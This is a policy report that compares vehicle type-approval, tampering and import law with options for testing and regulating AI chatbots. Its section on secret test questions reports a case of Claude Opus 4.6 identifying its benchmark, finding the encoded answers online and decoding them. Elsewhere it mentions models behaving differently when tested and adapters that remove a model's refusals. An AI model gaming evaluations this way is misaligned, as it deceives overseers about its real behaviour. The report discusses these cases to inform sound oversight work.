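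Authorities could also test a chatbot after its release by having inspectors use it through ordinary customer accounts. Inspectors could mix test questions with everyday requests, which would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. This method would not work for behaviour that depends on rare or dangerous situations, and inspectors would have less control over the settings.

### Secret and published questions

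A headlamp manufacturer knows in advance where the laboratory will measure the beam. This does little harm because a lamp that lights those points properly will usually light the road between them too. But a language model may learn the answers to published questions without behaving any better on others. It may also find the answers during the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's March 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them.

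The network's guide therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private, and Gray Swan does so for its benchmarks. But another authority cannot judge a test whose questions it has never seen. It would not notice the ambiguous task about the doctor, or a question that makes no sense in its language. A company that fails the test would also find it hard to challenge the result. The second joint exercise used public data sets, so anyone can check them for such mistakes, but developers can also train on the questions.

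Authorities could publish the definition, the grading instructions, the settings and some sample questions, but draw the actual test questions from a secret pool that they share with each other. They could regularly replace questions and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check their quality. Similarly, the new rules on automated driving make the requirements public but let the assessor choose the scenarios.

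Even a well-guarded pool of test questions would be hard to keep secret from some developers. A laboratory can test Qwen on its own computers without Alibaba seeing the questions, but to test a closed model it normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer could keep them and train its next model on them. To prevent this, the laboratory would need either a protected testing environment or new questions for each test.

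If laboratories use new questions, they also have to check that the sets are equally difficult. They could do this by giving both sets to the same few reference models. If the models refuse 96% of the requests in one set but only 92% in the other, the sets are not equally difficult, and a chatbot's score on one should not count as its score on the other without an adjustment.

Tests for some requirements do not need to be secret. For example, a regulator can publish a test that checks whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine at the start of every conversation. Publishing it does no harm, because a developer that trains its chatbot to always pass has done what the law requires.

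## How countries could recognise each other's AI standards and assessments

Countries can cooperate on AI standards in four main ways: shared principles, common technical standards, acceptance of foreign test reports and acceptance of foreign approvals. Each leaves a government less freedom than the one before. For example, a government that accepts a foreign laboratory's test reports can still refuse a product that the foreign authority has approved, but one that accepts foreign approvals cannot. Most AI diplomacy so far has used shared principles, the weakest of the four.

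### What each route obliges a country to do

Suppose Singapore and Japan both want chatbots to refuse requests for help with fraud. If they only share principles, they jointly declare that AI should not help criminals, but neither has to change its law or look at the other's tests.

With a common technical standard, both countries use the same definition of a refusal, the same grading instructions and the same method of sampling 500 questions. A developer can prepare for one test instead of two, and officials can compare the results. But Japan may still insist on repeating the test in its own laboratory.

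Countries that disagree about how safe a chatbot must be can still share the work of testing it. If Japan agrees to accept foreign test reports, it has to treat their results as valid, but its own authority decides what follows from them. For example, a laboratory in Singapore might count 483 refusals out of 500, or 96.6%. If Singapore requires 95% and Japan requires 97%, the chatbot passes in Singapore and fails in Japan on the same test result.

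A country that accepts foreign approvals gives up this decision too. Once Singapore had approved the chatbot, Japan would have to allow it onto the market, as parties to the 1958 Agreement must do with headlamps. The two governments would first have to agree on a pass mark, and Japan would have to trust Singapore's approval authority as well as its laboratories.

| Route | What a country must do | What it can still decide | Closest AI example |
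|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Nothing legally binding | Its laws, tests and approvals | Paris Call |
| Common technical standards | Use the agreed method where it has adopted it | Whether to repeat a test, and what counts as a pass | ISO/IEC 42001, for company processes |
| Foreign test reports | Accept results from agreed foreign bodies | What counts as a pass | Article 39 of the AI Act, if the EU concludes an agreement |
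| Foreign approvals | Admit products approved abroad | How people may use them, and emergency bans | UN Regulation on automated driving, once in force |

### The declarations of November 2026

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom among the governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. It does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta.

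Much of the text concerns testing. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by shared technical standards and tools. They want the international network behind the joint tests to help make results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to set up a public repository. An official in Norway could then read a Japanese evaluation and know what it measured, but Norway would not be obliged to use it.

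The companies' duties are similarly loose. They must comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and the word "recognized" allows a government to adopt another country's standard. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. That is hard to dispute legally, although a common format for results would help with any later agreement on test reports.

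The United Kingdom hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
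- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK government has promised that its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It is also making the institute's expertise available to other countries. A country with no testers of its own could start relying on British results without a treaty.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. A drawback of this order is that Britain will have no general AI approval for other countries to accept until Parliament passes such a law.

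At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he thought countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Governments that adopted common methods would be following the second route, but they would still have to write those methods.

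Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to join. Companies in these two countries develop most of the strongest models, so an agreement without the two countries would consist largely of countries that import models. Importing countries do have some influence, because they can require a test before a model enters their markets.

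The American government has so far preferred a lighter approach. In September 2026, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). EU leaders see a new opportunity after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They have renewed their push for a global pact, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects it to take time, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

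### Europe's late standards

Inspectors can check a company against a technical standard clause by clause, which they cannot do with a declaration. Auditors in Brazil and Germany can certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 using the same text. But this is a process standard, so two countries can both accept the certificate without agreeing on how a chatbot should behave.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a standard gains legal force in the EU only through a citation in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The paper adds that standards matter especially for AI because the AI Act describes outcomes and processes without prescribing how to achieve them.

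Even a careful assessment of a product does not give this benefit if it uses another method. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes an assessment of facial emotion recognition that used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is useful for structured evaluation, but it is not a harmonised standard and cannot replace the procedure the Act requires.

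European standards for AI are well behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

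The first standard, EN 18286:2026, came out in summer 2026, as Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* notes. It had no legal effect until the Official Journal cited it in October, 41 months after the Commission's request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. A provider that follows this quality-management standard must still find its own way to show that a system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

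By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models such as Qwen. It points providers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but the Parliament's researchers stress that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. A foreign regulator that wanted to align with the EU on such models could copy the code but would have no harmonised test to use with it.

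The Commission proposed reforming the whole European standards system in October. European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission expects its changes to reduce this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the EU can fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Companies could use interim documents to support compliance while a full standard was being developed. The proposal would also make it easier to use specifications from outside the European system, so a method from the international testing network might one day qualify. The Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

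Who writes the standards is also disputed. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The group argued that the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable, even though private institutions were designing potentially far-reaching rules.

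The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews what they produce. The Ombudsman still asked the Commission to press these bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. This criticism is mild, but it matters outside Europe because a foreign government deciding whether to adopt a European standard would also want to know who wrote it and why.

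### Assessments by foreign bodies

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body in a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The EU must first conclude an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls on the Commission to pursue such agreements and links them to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*).

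A laboratory in Singapore that gained this status would apply European requirements rather than Singapore's own AI rules, and the Singaporean government's opinion of the product would not matter. Article 39 is therefore closer to the third route than the fourth, even though notified bodies issue certificates as well as test reports.

The EU's older mutual recognition agreements with countries such as the United States, Japan and Australia work in largely the same way, with laboratories in the exporting country testing goods against the importing country's rules. The agreements cover listed types of product, such as telecommunications equipment, and the lists were not written with chatbots in mind. Singapore and Finland went further in 2021, when they agreed to accept each other's cybersecurity labels for smart home devices as equivalent to their own. This is close to accepting a foreign approval,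 but for a much narrower set of requirements than most AI laws contain.

Article 39 would affect few AI systems even if the EU signed many agreements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list themselves, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, without a notified body. The exception is biometrics, where a provider needs an outside assessment unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. As more standards appear, providers will need notified bodies less, whether European or foreign. AI inside products such as lifts or medical devices follows the procedures for those products, which often do involve an outside body. The Singapore housing assistant would need no outside assessment, because its main duty in Europe is to disclose that it is AI, and nobody has to certify this before launch.

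Self-assessment makes mutual recognition harder, because if a provider has only declared its own compliance, another country has no independent result to accept. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, CeSIA and two other groups point out that the most demanding duties on frontier models rest on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Such checks would also give foreign governments independent results to recognise.

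Governments also need a way to judge each other's laboratories. National accreditation bodies check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, and many belong to the international ILAC and IAF arrangements, under which they accept one another's accreditations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks must be extended to AI. It also recommends that one standard lead to two certificates, one for the company's management system and one for the product.

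*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national AI governance, counts membership of an international accreditation association (ILAC or IAF), AI cooperation agreements and joint investigations towards a country's capacity for mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement. A country could have all of these and still accept no foreign AI tests. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory measures competently, but mutual recognition also requires both countries to want to measure the same thing.

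### Three American state laws

American states have written similar laws for developers of the most advanced models but have not agreed to recognise one another's procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

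These requirements differ in degree, so a developer can satisfy all of them at once. If it discovered an incident on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, it would have until Thursday to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. It could send both states the same report on Thursday if the incident met both legal definitions. However, California shortens its limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials in California and New York might find evidence from the Illinois audit useful, but they have no duty to accept it in place of their own requirements.

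California's law contains a small recognition clause. If the state's emergency services office decides that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's own, developers can comply by following the federal rule. The clause does not cover reports made under another state's law.

Many companies would prefer pre-emption, meaning a single federal law that overrides state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that 50 different state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and Congress had already declined to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

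The dispute returned in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the pre-emption wording because it was "not precise enough".

The worry about start-ups is weak for the Californian and New York laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is stronger for state rules on chatbots or recruitment software, which can affect much smaller companies. Federal pre-emption would end the differences between state laws at once, but Congress would choose the level of safety. A federal minimum that states could exceed would save less paperwork but let Illinois keep its audits.

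### The case for harmonising

Supporters of harmonisation usually argue first that it lowers costs. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that certified systems get easier access to foreign markets, avoid duplicate compliance costs and carry less liability risk. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* says that without common standards, every provider would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare cases.

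The savings will probably be smaller than for cars, because the joint tests found that safety in one language does not reliably predict safety in another. A developer would still have to pay for a test in each language. But some countries share a language, so one test of the housing assistant in Malay could serve Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei.

Market access is a particular concern for small countries because a company may decide that a few hundred thousand customers are not worth a separate test. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. Few small states can afford to do all the testing themselves. If Barbados accepted foreign test reports, it could set its own pass mark without having to run the tests. Barbadian developers would also benefit if larger countries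 accepted reports from a laboratory in Bridgetown.

In a July 2026 speech reported in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Guterres said that "safety travels with the technology" if governments share an approach to testing, to measuring risk and to deciding who is responsible. A developer in a country with weak rules can serve users almost anywhere over the internet, and common requirements would remove the advantage of moving to such a country.

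However, mutual recognition could bring that advantage back. If every country had to accept every approval, developers could apply to the most lenient authority, much as European carmakers could before the diesel scandal. Common rules prevent this only if somebody also checks the authorities that apply them.

### The case against

One objection is that governments could commit themselves too early to the wrong rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than leaving AI governance fragmented. Their paper is about international institutions, but tests can become entrenched too. European standards take six years on average, so one published in 2026 would typically have been started in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

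Governments can limit this risk by agreeing on the parts of a test that are likely to last, such as how to draw a sample, record the settings and report the uncertainty. They can leave the test questions out of the treaty and replace them often, as China's standard requires developers to do every month. This does not help if the whole approach to testing turns out to be wrong, so any agreement would also need an easy way for countries to leave.

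Others fear that countries will settle for the weakest standard they can all accept. CeSIA makes this kind of complaint about the Paris Call, since a text that suits nine governments and nine companies is unlikely to demand much from any of them. The usual reply is that a common minimum does not stop anyone from asking for more. Norway, for example, can sign the Paris Call and still pass a strict law.

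That reply works for principles, technical standards and test reports, but not for approvals. A country that must admit every product approved abroad cannot hold those products to its own stricter rule, and applying the rule only to its own developers would put them at a disadvantage. Governments can limit this problem by accepting foreign approvals one requirement at a time, as they do for vehicles, and starting where their rules already agree, such as on disclosure at the start of a chat.

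The objection about democratic choice is harder to answer. A standards committee that decides how many harmful replies a chatbot may give is making a political decision, even if it looks like a technical one. Corporate Europe Observatory raised this problem within the EU, where the European Commission at least reviews the finished standards. Voters in a country that imports those standards don't have that safeguard. Europe's own leaders would not accept that position. EUbusiness reports that Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission vice-president, said of the October reform that Europe must "set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere".

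Countries could address much of this concern by accepting each other's test reports but not each other's approvals, because each parliament could still choose its own pass mark. This approach would not be enough where the grading itself is political. Laboratories in Shanghai and Washington could count refusals the same way, but they could not agree on what counts as an acceptable answer about Taiwan.

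## How vehicle law treats altered and imported vehicles

An approval covers a vehicle as the laboratory tested it, but many vehicles change afterwards. A conversion company may turn a bare van into an ambulance, an owner may fit a new exhaust, or a carmaker may send out new brake software. Other vehicles are imported into countries whose rules they were not built to meet. Vehicle law has separate rules for these cases, and someone other than the original manufacturer may have to show that the vehicle complies.

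### Completing another company's vehicle

Suppose a carmaker sells a van with an empty back, and a smaller company turns it into an ambulance by adding seats, cupboards and stretcher mountings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) allows the two companies to use multi-stage type approval. The carmaker obtains an approval for the base van, and the conversion company obtains a second approval, which builds on the first, for the finished ambulance.

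Each company is responsible for its own stage. The converter is responsible for the approval and conformity of production of everything it adds. It is responsible for the brakes that the carmaker already had approved only if it alters them so much that their approval becomes invalid. The finished ambulance must still meet the same requirements as one from a single factory.

This only works if the converter knows enough about the van, so before granting either approval, the authority must check that the companies have suitable arrangements for exchanging documents and information, including details of any parts that still lack approval. AI Singapore voluntarily gave the next developer similar information when it warned that its version of Qwen had not been aligned for safety.

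### Approving one part or one vehicle

EU law distinguishes two kinds of vehicle part. An authority can approve a component, such as a headlamp, independently of any vehicle. It can approve a "separate technical unit", such as a replacement silencer, only for specified types of vehicle, because the noise also depends on the engine. In both cases, the part's maker can apply without the carmaker's involvement.

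UN Regulation 90 requires replacement brake parts to be tested against the originals. The laboratory measures how strongly the vehicle slows at different brake pressures, first with the original pads and then with the replacements. Over the upper two-thirds of the resulting curve, the two sets of results must be within 15% of each other. A pad that grips much harder than the original also fails, since it could upset the balance of braking between the front and rear wheels. An AI authority could similarly test an adapter by comparing the model's refusals with and without it, but the result would apply only to that model.

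National law mostly governs what owners do to a car after registration. In Germany, a car's operating permit lapses if an alteration changes the kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger other road users, or worsens its emissions or noise. The permit generally survives if the owner fits an approved part in the way its approval requires, so owners have a good reason to buy approved parts.

Individual approval covers a single vehicle. The owner, the manufacturer, its representative or an importer can apply for it. Importers use it for large American pickups that have no EU type approval. The European Union also lets makers of fire engines and of vehicles for quarries, ports and airports choose between type approval and individual approval.

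An authority approving a single vehicle cannot crash-test it, so it relies more on documents and inspection. A country may waive some of the usual requirements if the vehicle meets alternatives that offer equivalent protection as far as practicable. This national approval is valid only in that country, but another country must accept it on request unless it has reasonable grounds to think the alternatives are not equivalent to its own. Governments therefore recognise an approval less automatically when it rests on less evidence.

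### Software updates from the carmaker

In 2018 Tesla sent out a software update over the internet that shortened the Model 3's stopping distance from 60 miles per hour by about 19 feet. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority had to approve the update. Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, require more of the manufacturer.

Under the Regulation, an authority first assesses how the manufacturer plans, tests, records and distributes updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer must then identify which vehicles the update is for, confirm that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects anything covered by an approval.

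Suppose a manufacturer prepares one update that changes the map's colours and another that changes how the brakes distribute force between the wheels. It can release the first after recording that the update affects no approval. If the second affects the braking approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, as it would after changing a headlamp. The manufacturer itself decides which updates affect an approval, so an authority may not learn of a wrong decision until it inspects the records.

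Each approval that depends on software can have its own identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the UN Regulation, so R79SWIN refers to the software behind a steering approval under Regulation 79. The manufacturer must change the RXSWIN when new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval documents. If it is not stored in the car, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

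The number identifies the approved state of the software and can stay the same through minor updates. A digital fingerprint of Qwen's weights would change if anyone altered a single parameter, even if the model behaved the same, so an authority would still have to decide which changes mattered.

Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to protect updates against tampering, and a car whose update fails must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. But it regulates manufacturers, so a workshop that overwrites a car's engine software holds no update certificate that authorities could withdraw.

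### Disabling safety equipment in the United States

The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) prohibits certain businesses from knowingly disabling vehicle equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 30122* lists them as manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses. A business may disable equipment temporarily if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is disabled, except for testing during repairs.

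This law does not cover private owners, so it prohibits a garage from removing a customer's working airbag but does not stop an owner from doing the same job at home. State law may still prohibit the alteration or bar the car from public roads.

The Secretary of Transportation can grant exemptions, including one for workshops that adapt vehicles for people with disabilities. Fitting hand controls, for example, may require a workshop to remove or alter safety equipment. The workshop must identify itself to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, put a label on the vehicle, and give the customer a list of the standards that the vehicle may no longer meet. The exemption allows some loss of protection for a specific purpose, but the customer and later owners can find out about it.

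### Removing emission controls

The Clean Air Act goes further than the safety rule because its ban on tampering covers everyone, including owners. Nobody may knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls after its sale. The Act also bans making, selling or installing a part if one of the part's principal effects is to defeat emission controls and the person knows, or should know, that it is for that use.

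These parts are often software. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) describes "delete tunes", files that reprogram the engine to run without its filters and catalysts. They also keep the "check engine" light off. Some owners install them to avoid maintenance, others to get more power or better fuel economy.

Many modifications are harmless, so the EPA needs a way to separate them from illegal ones. According to Bodine (2020), in *EPA Tampering Policy*, the agency typically takes no civil action against people who had documents at the time that gave them a "reasonable basis" to conclude that emissions would not get worse. The policy gives six examples:

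- A repair restores the vehicle to its certified configuration.
- A replacement exhaust-cleaning system for an older vehicle passes emissions tests.
- A new cleaning system goes into a vehicle built without one and should lower its emissions.
- A vehicle with the same alteration passes the tests that apply to it.
- The EPA has certified the part or the alteration.
- California has exempted it.

Where the EPA's policy relies on tests, the maker of a part should normally test the worst case among the vehicles the part is intended for. The altered vehicle should also perform the same way during the test as outside it, which would rule out software like Volkswagen's. The EPA checks the documents only when it investigates and does not approve them in advance. The policy excludes changes to the onboard diagnostic system, the software that monitors the emission controls, even if emissions stay the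 same.

The EPA compares a repaired part with the vehicle's certified configuration, not with the vehicle's condition when it reached the shop. A mechanic who receives a truck without a filter can restore the emission controls or decline the job, and should not face EPA enforcement in either case. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for a company that fine-tunes a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. If the regulator measured only the latest change, each company in a chain could weaken the model a little and point out that it had barely altered what it received.

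### California's exemptions and a private alternative

California requires approval before an added or modified vehicle part can be sold. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a replacement part needs no approval if it is functionally identical to the original. For an added or modified part, the manufacturer must show through tests or engineering analysis that the vehicle will stay within its emission standards and that its diagnostic system will still work. If the California Air Resources Board agrees, it issues an executive order exempting the part from the state's ban on such modifications.

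EPA (2026) puts the approval time for aftermarket emissions parts in California at 12 to 18 months, whereas Arnold & Porter cites a state spokesperson who gives an average of 90 days. The two figures may have different starting points, such as the first application and the completed file. A new Californian law, SB 1069, lets manufacturers sell parts conditionally while the state finishes its technical review (Roberto, 2026, *California streamlines aftermarket emissions part approvals*).

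The federal government has recognised a private alternative to California's certification process. In a White House memorandum of 29 June 2026, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, President Trump complained that California had the only recognised process, though Arnold & Porter points out that the EPA has its own voluntary programme for cars and light trucks. Two days after the memorandum, the EPA accepted certificates from SEMA, the trade association for makers of aftermarket parts.

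Hall (2026), the EPA's enforcement chief, wrote to SEMA that manufacturers and sellers "may ordinarily rely" on one of these certificates. The EPA based this position on SEMA's description of its tests and can still investigate individual parts. But SEMA represents the companies whose products it certifies, and Hall's letter does not require independent audits of SEMA's testing.

SEMA News describes the certificate as a way to show compliance in the 49 states other than California. It does not replace California's order, although the test data can support a later application there. Sellers should still check state law because a number of other states have followed California's lead, according to Foley & Lardner's *EPA Issues Revised Anti-Tampering Enforcement Policy*.

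### How many trucks lost their controls

The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners and workshops had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, or roughly 15% of the diesel pickups originally certified with these controls. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides, the same amount that 9 million additional trucks with working controls would emit.

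Investigators counted the trucks using the sales records of 26 companies. They assumed that each delete tune or tuning device sold meant one altered truck, because manufacturers typically lock the software to a single vehicle's identification number. Some buyers may never have installed what they bought, which would make the count too high. But the count leaves out companies that the EPA had not investigated, other types of vehicle, and trucks that kept their hardware but ran on altered software. The EPA therefore stresses that this is not a national estimate, and the national total is probably higher.

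The EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. It reports that in those four fiscal years it concluded 172 civil cases, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Is Not on Track to Reach Its National Compliance Initiative* (2023) found the agency behind on 10 of the initiative's 40 measures and deliverables. The agency's enforcement office replied in *OECA OGC Response to Final OIG Report 23-E-0006* (2023) that it had addressed over 539,000 violations in three years and obtained more than $49.5 million in civil penalties.

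That averages about $92 per violation. The legal maximum in 2020 was $4,819 for each defeat device, and $48,192 for each act of tampering by a manufacturer or dealer. Even a small penalty per device adds up for a company that has sold thousands, but the average suggests that sellers rarely paid close to the maximum.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The EPA removed defeat devices from its top enforcement priorities for 2024 to 2027, according to SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*. In January 2026, the Justice Department went further and ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over these devices and to drop pending ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations. Civil enforcement may continue,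 according to Guillén's *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (2026).

The department adopted an argument that a convicted repair-shop owner had made on appeal. She argued that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain diagnostic software, so tampering with it can be a civil violation but not a crime. According to CBS News, career lawyers at the EPA countered that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as at the time of sale. The government then dismissed the case before the appeals court decided it.

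Some people and companies that had already been convicted also benefited. President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic in November 2025 and nine more people in summer 2026, as Carscoops' *Trump Pardons 9 Diesel Tuners For Deleting Emissions Controls* (2026) reports. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), which represented the company.

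The June memorandum changed less than its title, "Freedom to Fix", suggests. It directed the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration. Arnold & Porter notes that such repairs were already lawful, and that the EPA's guidance of 1 July did not explicitly rule out enforcement against individuals.

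In July 2026, the EPA proposed a change that could have a greater effect. Many diesel trucks need a fluid that helps remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and their engines lose power if it runs out. The proposal would remove this restriction. Eight environmental and science groups oppose the plan in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, emissions of nitrogen oxides between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. The 2% is an assumption, not a forecast, but the loss of power gives drivers a reason to refill the tank even when no one inspects their trucks.

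### Importing a vehicle built for another market

An American who wants to import a ten-year-old car built for Germany usually needs one of NHTSA's registered importers to convert it. The agency must first decide that the model is eligible. Usually, the car must be "substantially similar" to one from the same model year that its manufacturer certified for sale in the United States, and an importer must be able to alter it readily to meet US safety standards. A German version of a car also sold in the United States may need little more than different lights and instruments.

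If there was no American version, the applicant has to use crash tests or other evidence to prove that the car can meet the standards. Crash tests can make this far more expensive because they destroy cars. Once NHTSA has accepted a model, other registered importers can use the same decision.

The importer posts a bond of 150% of the car's declared value and normally has 120 days to finish the work. It then certifies that the car complies and sends NHTSA the evidence. The agency has 30 days to ask for an inspection before the importer may release the car. If the importer cannot make the car comply, the car must be exported or destroyed. The importer also takes on the manufacturer's duty to notify owners of safety defects and remedy them, so American authorities can hold a company responsible even if the original manufacturer had no part in the import.

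None of these safety requirements applies to a car that is at least 25 years old. Today, someone could import a car built in November 2001 without a registered importer, but would need one for an identical car built in November 2002. The EPA separately exempts cars from emission standards if they are at least 21 years old and still in their original condition. Age is easy to check, and old cars are few and usually travel short distances. Age would be a poor reason to exempt an AI model, because people can make as many copies of an old model as they like.

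### What to regulate, and when

Legislators who want to stop people from weakening a product's safeguards can aim their rules at different targets:

| Target | Vehicle example | Who bears the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Clean Air Act ban on tampering | Anyone who knowingly disables the controls | It often happens out of sight |
| The part | Ban on defeat devices, California's approvals | Makers, sellers and installers | Some parts also have lawful uses |
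| The business | "Make inoperative" rule | Manufacturers, dealers, repairers and others | Owners can do the work themselves |
| The result | German rule on operating permits | The owner | An inspector has to notice the change |

Rules on parts let a small agency reach many vehicles. The EPA could trace 550,000 altered trucks through 26 companies because the companies sold their products, kept records and locked each copy to one truck. But someone who makes an adapter that removes a model's refusals can put it online for free, without a lock or a list of customers. An authority could still ask the website to remove it, but could not count the altered models or find their users in the same way.

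The "principal effect" test would also be harder to apply to AI. An adapter whose only function is to stop a model from refusing would be an easy case. But a model fine-tuned to write crime novels might also give more help with real crimes, and its maker may not have intended or even noticed this.

Checking the result avoids arguments about the maker's purpose. An inspector who measures a truck's exhaust does not need to know who removed the filter or why. The truck's own diagnostic system may not reveal the missing filter, because a delete tune turns off its warnings. An AI authority would similarly have to test a modified model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the model's description of its safeguards.

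Legislators also have to decide whether to approve changes in advance or investigate them later. Advance approval delays careful manufacturers as well as careless ones, which is why California now allows some sales during the review. Later enforcement is less burdensome and allows harmless changes immediately, but it depends on the government's willingness to act. In January 2026, the threat of prosecution under the federal ban on tampering largely disappeared, although the wording of the ban did not change.

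Regulation 156 and the American import rules combine the two approaches. An authority vets the company first, lets it do much of the work, and can still examine individual changes or vehicles. The authority saves time and keeps control, but only because it knows the company and can withdraw its certificate or registration. It has no such control over an anonymous person who downloads an AI model and alters it at home.

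## When a fine-tuned model counts as a new model

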